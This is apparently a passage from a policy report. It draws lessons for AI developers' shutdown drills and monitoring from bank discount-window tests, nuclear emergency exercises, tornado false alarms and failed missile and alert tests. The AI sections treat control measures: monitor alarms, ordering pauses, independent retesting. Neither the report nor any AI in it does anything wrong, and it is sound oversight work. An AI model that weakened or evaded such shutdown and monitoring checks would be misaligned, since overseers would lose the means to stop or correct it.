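It is harder to find out how many banks test, because the Federal Reserve publishes individual loans only after two years and doesn't label test loans. Huther and Gohel (2025), in *Learning from banks' 2023 borrowing from the Fed*, looked for clues such as small, round sums and concluded that most borrowers were probably testing. Some had done so only once. A large bank told Reuters in 2023 that it had last tested before 2010 (*Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed*, Cyprus Mail, 2023). The Federal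 Reserve has also tested whether it could lend to many banks at once (*Fed stress-testing operational readiness of discount window*, Risk.net).

The evidence so far concerns deserved trust. The best evidence on felt trust is what banks pay to avoid the Federal Reserve's discount window. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, looked for banks that borrowed from other institutions at a higher rate than the Federal Reserve was charging. In the year from May 2023, small American banks paid more than the discount window rate for over half of the money they borrowed in the main overnight market. Even banks that were prepared to use the window were reluctant to do so. During the turmoil of March 2023, banks that paid extra could on average have got three quarters of the money from the Federal Reserve with collateral they had already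 pledged.

These loans differ in that banks must pledge collateral to the Federal Reserve but not to each other in that market. Armantier and colleagues argue that this can't explain much of the extra cost, since most of that collateral has few other uses.

An attempt to lead by example had no lasting effect either. In March 2020 the eight largest American banks announced that they had borrowed from the discount window, partly to show other banks that it was safe. Signs of stigma faded quickly after that crisis but returned in mid-2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

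Banks describe themselves as much more willing, rating their willingness to borrow under stress at just over 4 out of 5 in the Federal Reserve's *January 2026 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (2026). But the results cover only 35 of the 100 institutions surveyed, and a favourable answer commits a bank to nothing. In June 2026 the head of the agency that insures American deposits acknowledged that the stigma problem was still unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). By October, regulators were planning to let banks count the window toward the cash reserves they must hold, which might reduce stigma (Bautzer, 2026, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*).

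Test loans may therefore have made more banks able to borrow without making them much more willing to. Staff at an AI company could be similarly reluctant to order a stop if colleagues see it as an admission of failure. Frequent, routine stops might make ordering one less embarrassing, but the banks' experience suggests the effect would be limited unless managers also quit punishing people for ordering needless stops.

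### Graded exercises at nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant released little radiation, but the emergency response was chaotic. The governor advised about 3,500 pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. Roughly 144,000 people left, which shows how little people trusted the official advice.

A presidential commission criticised the lack of planning, and in 1980 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, made workable emergency plans a condition of running a plant. Each plant must now hold a full graded exercise every two years, rather than every year as the NRC first required, with smaller drills in between. State and local governments take part. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle, which makes it harder for staff to learn one script, and they include an armed attack and an accident that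 releases no radiation.

Federal agencies, as well as the plant's owner, evaluate how well each exercise went. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff and check whether the company's own review finds the mistakes the inspectors saw. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the state and local governments and publishes a report on each exercise. If FEMA finds a fault serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect residents, the governments must correct it within 120 days, usually by repeating that part of the exercise.

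The NRC also publishes a score for each plant's emergency decisions. In drills, exercises and real events, staff have to classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend what residents should do. The score is the percentage of these tasks that staff complete correctly and on time over two years, and inspectors give extra attention to plants that score below 90 per cent. An AI developer could publish a similar score for whether its responders classified alerts correctly and ordered pauses in time.

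The score is an imperfect measure of deserved trust. Staff usually know when an exercise will take place, even if they don't know the scenario, and no American plant since Three Mile Island has had an accident that required a large evacuation. But officials have used the plans in other emergencies. When a chemical tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, in December 1982, they evacuated about 17,000 people with the help of plans written for a nearby nuclear plant.

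There is little sign that the exercises restored felt trust. In CBS News polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent just after Three Mile Island. By 1986, after plants had held graded exercises for several years, it was 34 per cent. The Chernobyl explosion that April explains much of the later fall, and CBS asked about new plants rather than emergency plans. Support might have been even lower without the exercises.

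The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a clearer case. In 1983 the county decided that no plan could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in one. The plant's owner held an exercise in February 1986 with its own employees standing in for local officials. A licensing board later found fundamental flaws in the plan. The company revised it and held another exercise, and in 1989 the NRC granted a full licence. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never went into commercial operation. The revised plan and second exercise satisfied the regulator but not the neighbours, who had never accepted that any plan could be good enough.

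### Do repeated alarms make people stop listening?

Drills and false alarms could reduce trust if people get used to ignoring them. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher. This suggests that people had become less likely to take shelter, although the study didn't observe what they did.

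Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys with more than 4,000 participants in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people would take shelter. Participants didn't know the rate, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) also found that false alarms had little effect on coastal residents who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the same summer. The surveys relied on what people said they did or would do, so they don't refute Simmons and Sutter, but they make a large effect less likely.

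People who handle alarms all day may react differently from people who get a few tornado warnings a year. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 87 per cent of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. AI responders who watch monitors are more like these nurses than like people in a tornado zone. A developer can probably hold a few shutdown drills a year without teaching its staff to ignore alarms, but a monitor that pages them with ten false alarms a week creates a real risk that they will start ignoring them.

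### When a failed test becomes public

An organisation may hide a failed test because it expects the news to damage trust. In June 2016 a British submarine test-fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida, and it went off course. The government had publicised earlier successes but said nothing about this failure. The following month, Parliament voted to replace Britain's Trident submarines. The Sunday Times revealed the failure in January 2017, and the argument that followed was mostly about why Parliament hadn't known.

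A second test failed in January 2024, when the missile fell into the sea near the submarine. The Ministry of Defence said the cause was specific to the test and the failure had no implications for the system's reliability. That may well be true, since the United States has fired the same type of missile successfully many times. But the ministry didn't publish the cause, so outsiders had to take its word, and it had already hidden one failure.

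Britain handled a less sensitive failure more openly. In April 2023 the government sent a test alert to mobile phones across the country. It reached about 80 per cent of compatible phones, but many customers of one network, Three, received nothing. The government acknowledged this and later used the system during storms, including an alert to about 3 million people in December 2024. It held a second national test in September 2025. The first test exposed a fault that would have been worse to discover in an emergency. Its effect on public trust is less clear, because these events show only that the government kept using the system.

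### What AI developers would need to copy

The more convincing tests tend to share four features: independent graders, published failures, repair followed by a retest, and resources to deal with a bad result. The American bank test had all four, if the new capital counts as the repair and the yearly tests that followed as the retests. The nuclear exercises have most of them, yet they didn't visibly restore public confidence. Together these features give outsiders good reasons for trust, but people may remain distrustful.

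| Feature | American bank test, 2009 | Nuclear exercises | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent graders | Three federal agencies | NRC and FEMA | Outside reviewers with limited scope |
| Published failures | Each bank's shortfall | Findings and scores | Some incidents; no drill results |
| Repair and retest | Six months to raise capital; later yearly tests | 120 days for serious faults | Some retests, by the developer itself |
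| Resources behind the result | Treasury capital | The owner's money; the plant can lose its licence | Spending on repairs; no public guarantee |

OpenAI has gone further than most developers toward independent grading, but it chose which week of the Hugging Face incident its outside reviewers examined. The permanent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could see more than those reviewers did. Europe's experience with bank supervision adds to the doubts about whether these evaluators would be independent, because national supervisors had a reason to be lenient even though they didn't work for the banks.

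Developers have begun to publish failures, but mainly failures in real incidents that outsiders already knew about or soon would. No developer has published the result of a shutdown drill, good or bad. The banks' experience should reassure developers who are nervous about doing so. Wells Fargo publicly failed its stress test on a Thursday and raised billions of dollars the next day. But its published result included the exact amount of capital it needed. A developer should likewise publish the fault, the repair and the date of the next test together.

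OpenAI retested its repairs before it resumed training in October, but it judged the results itself, and METR and Redwood hadn't verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. By contrast, when there is a serious fault in the protection of a nuclear plant's neighbours, FEMA, not just the plant, has to be satisfied that it is gone. The easiest improvement for OpenAI would be to let the reviewers who found a weakness test the repair.

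The resources a developer has ready for a failed test may matter most, because they make it easier to grade the test honestly. If the only remedy for a failed shutdown test is to withdraw a model that earns billions, everyone involved has a reason to call the result a pass. A developer could prepare by keeping an older model and enough spare machines ready for hospitals and other critical customers, and by setting aside money to compensate the rest. It could then promise in advance to restrict the model until it passes a retest. No leading developer has published such a guarantee.
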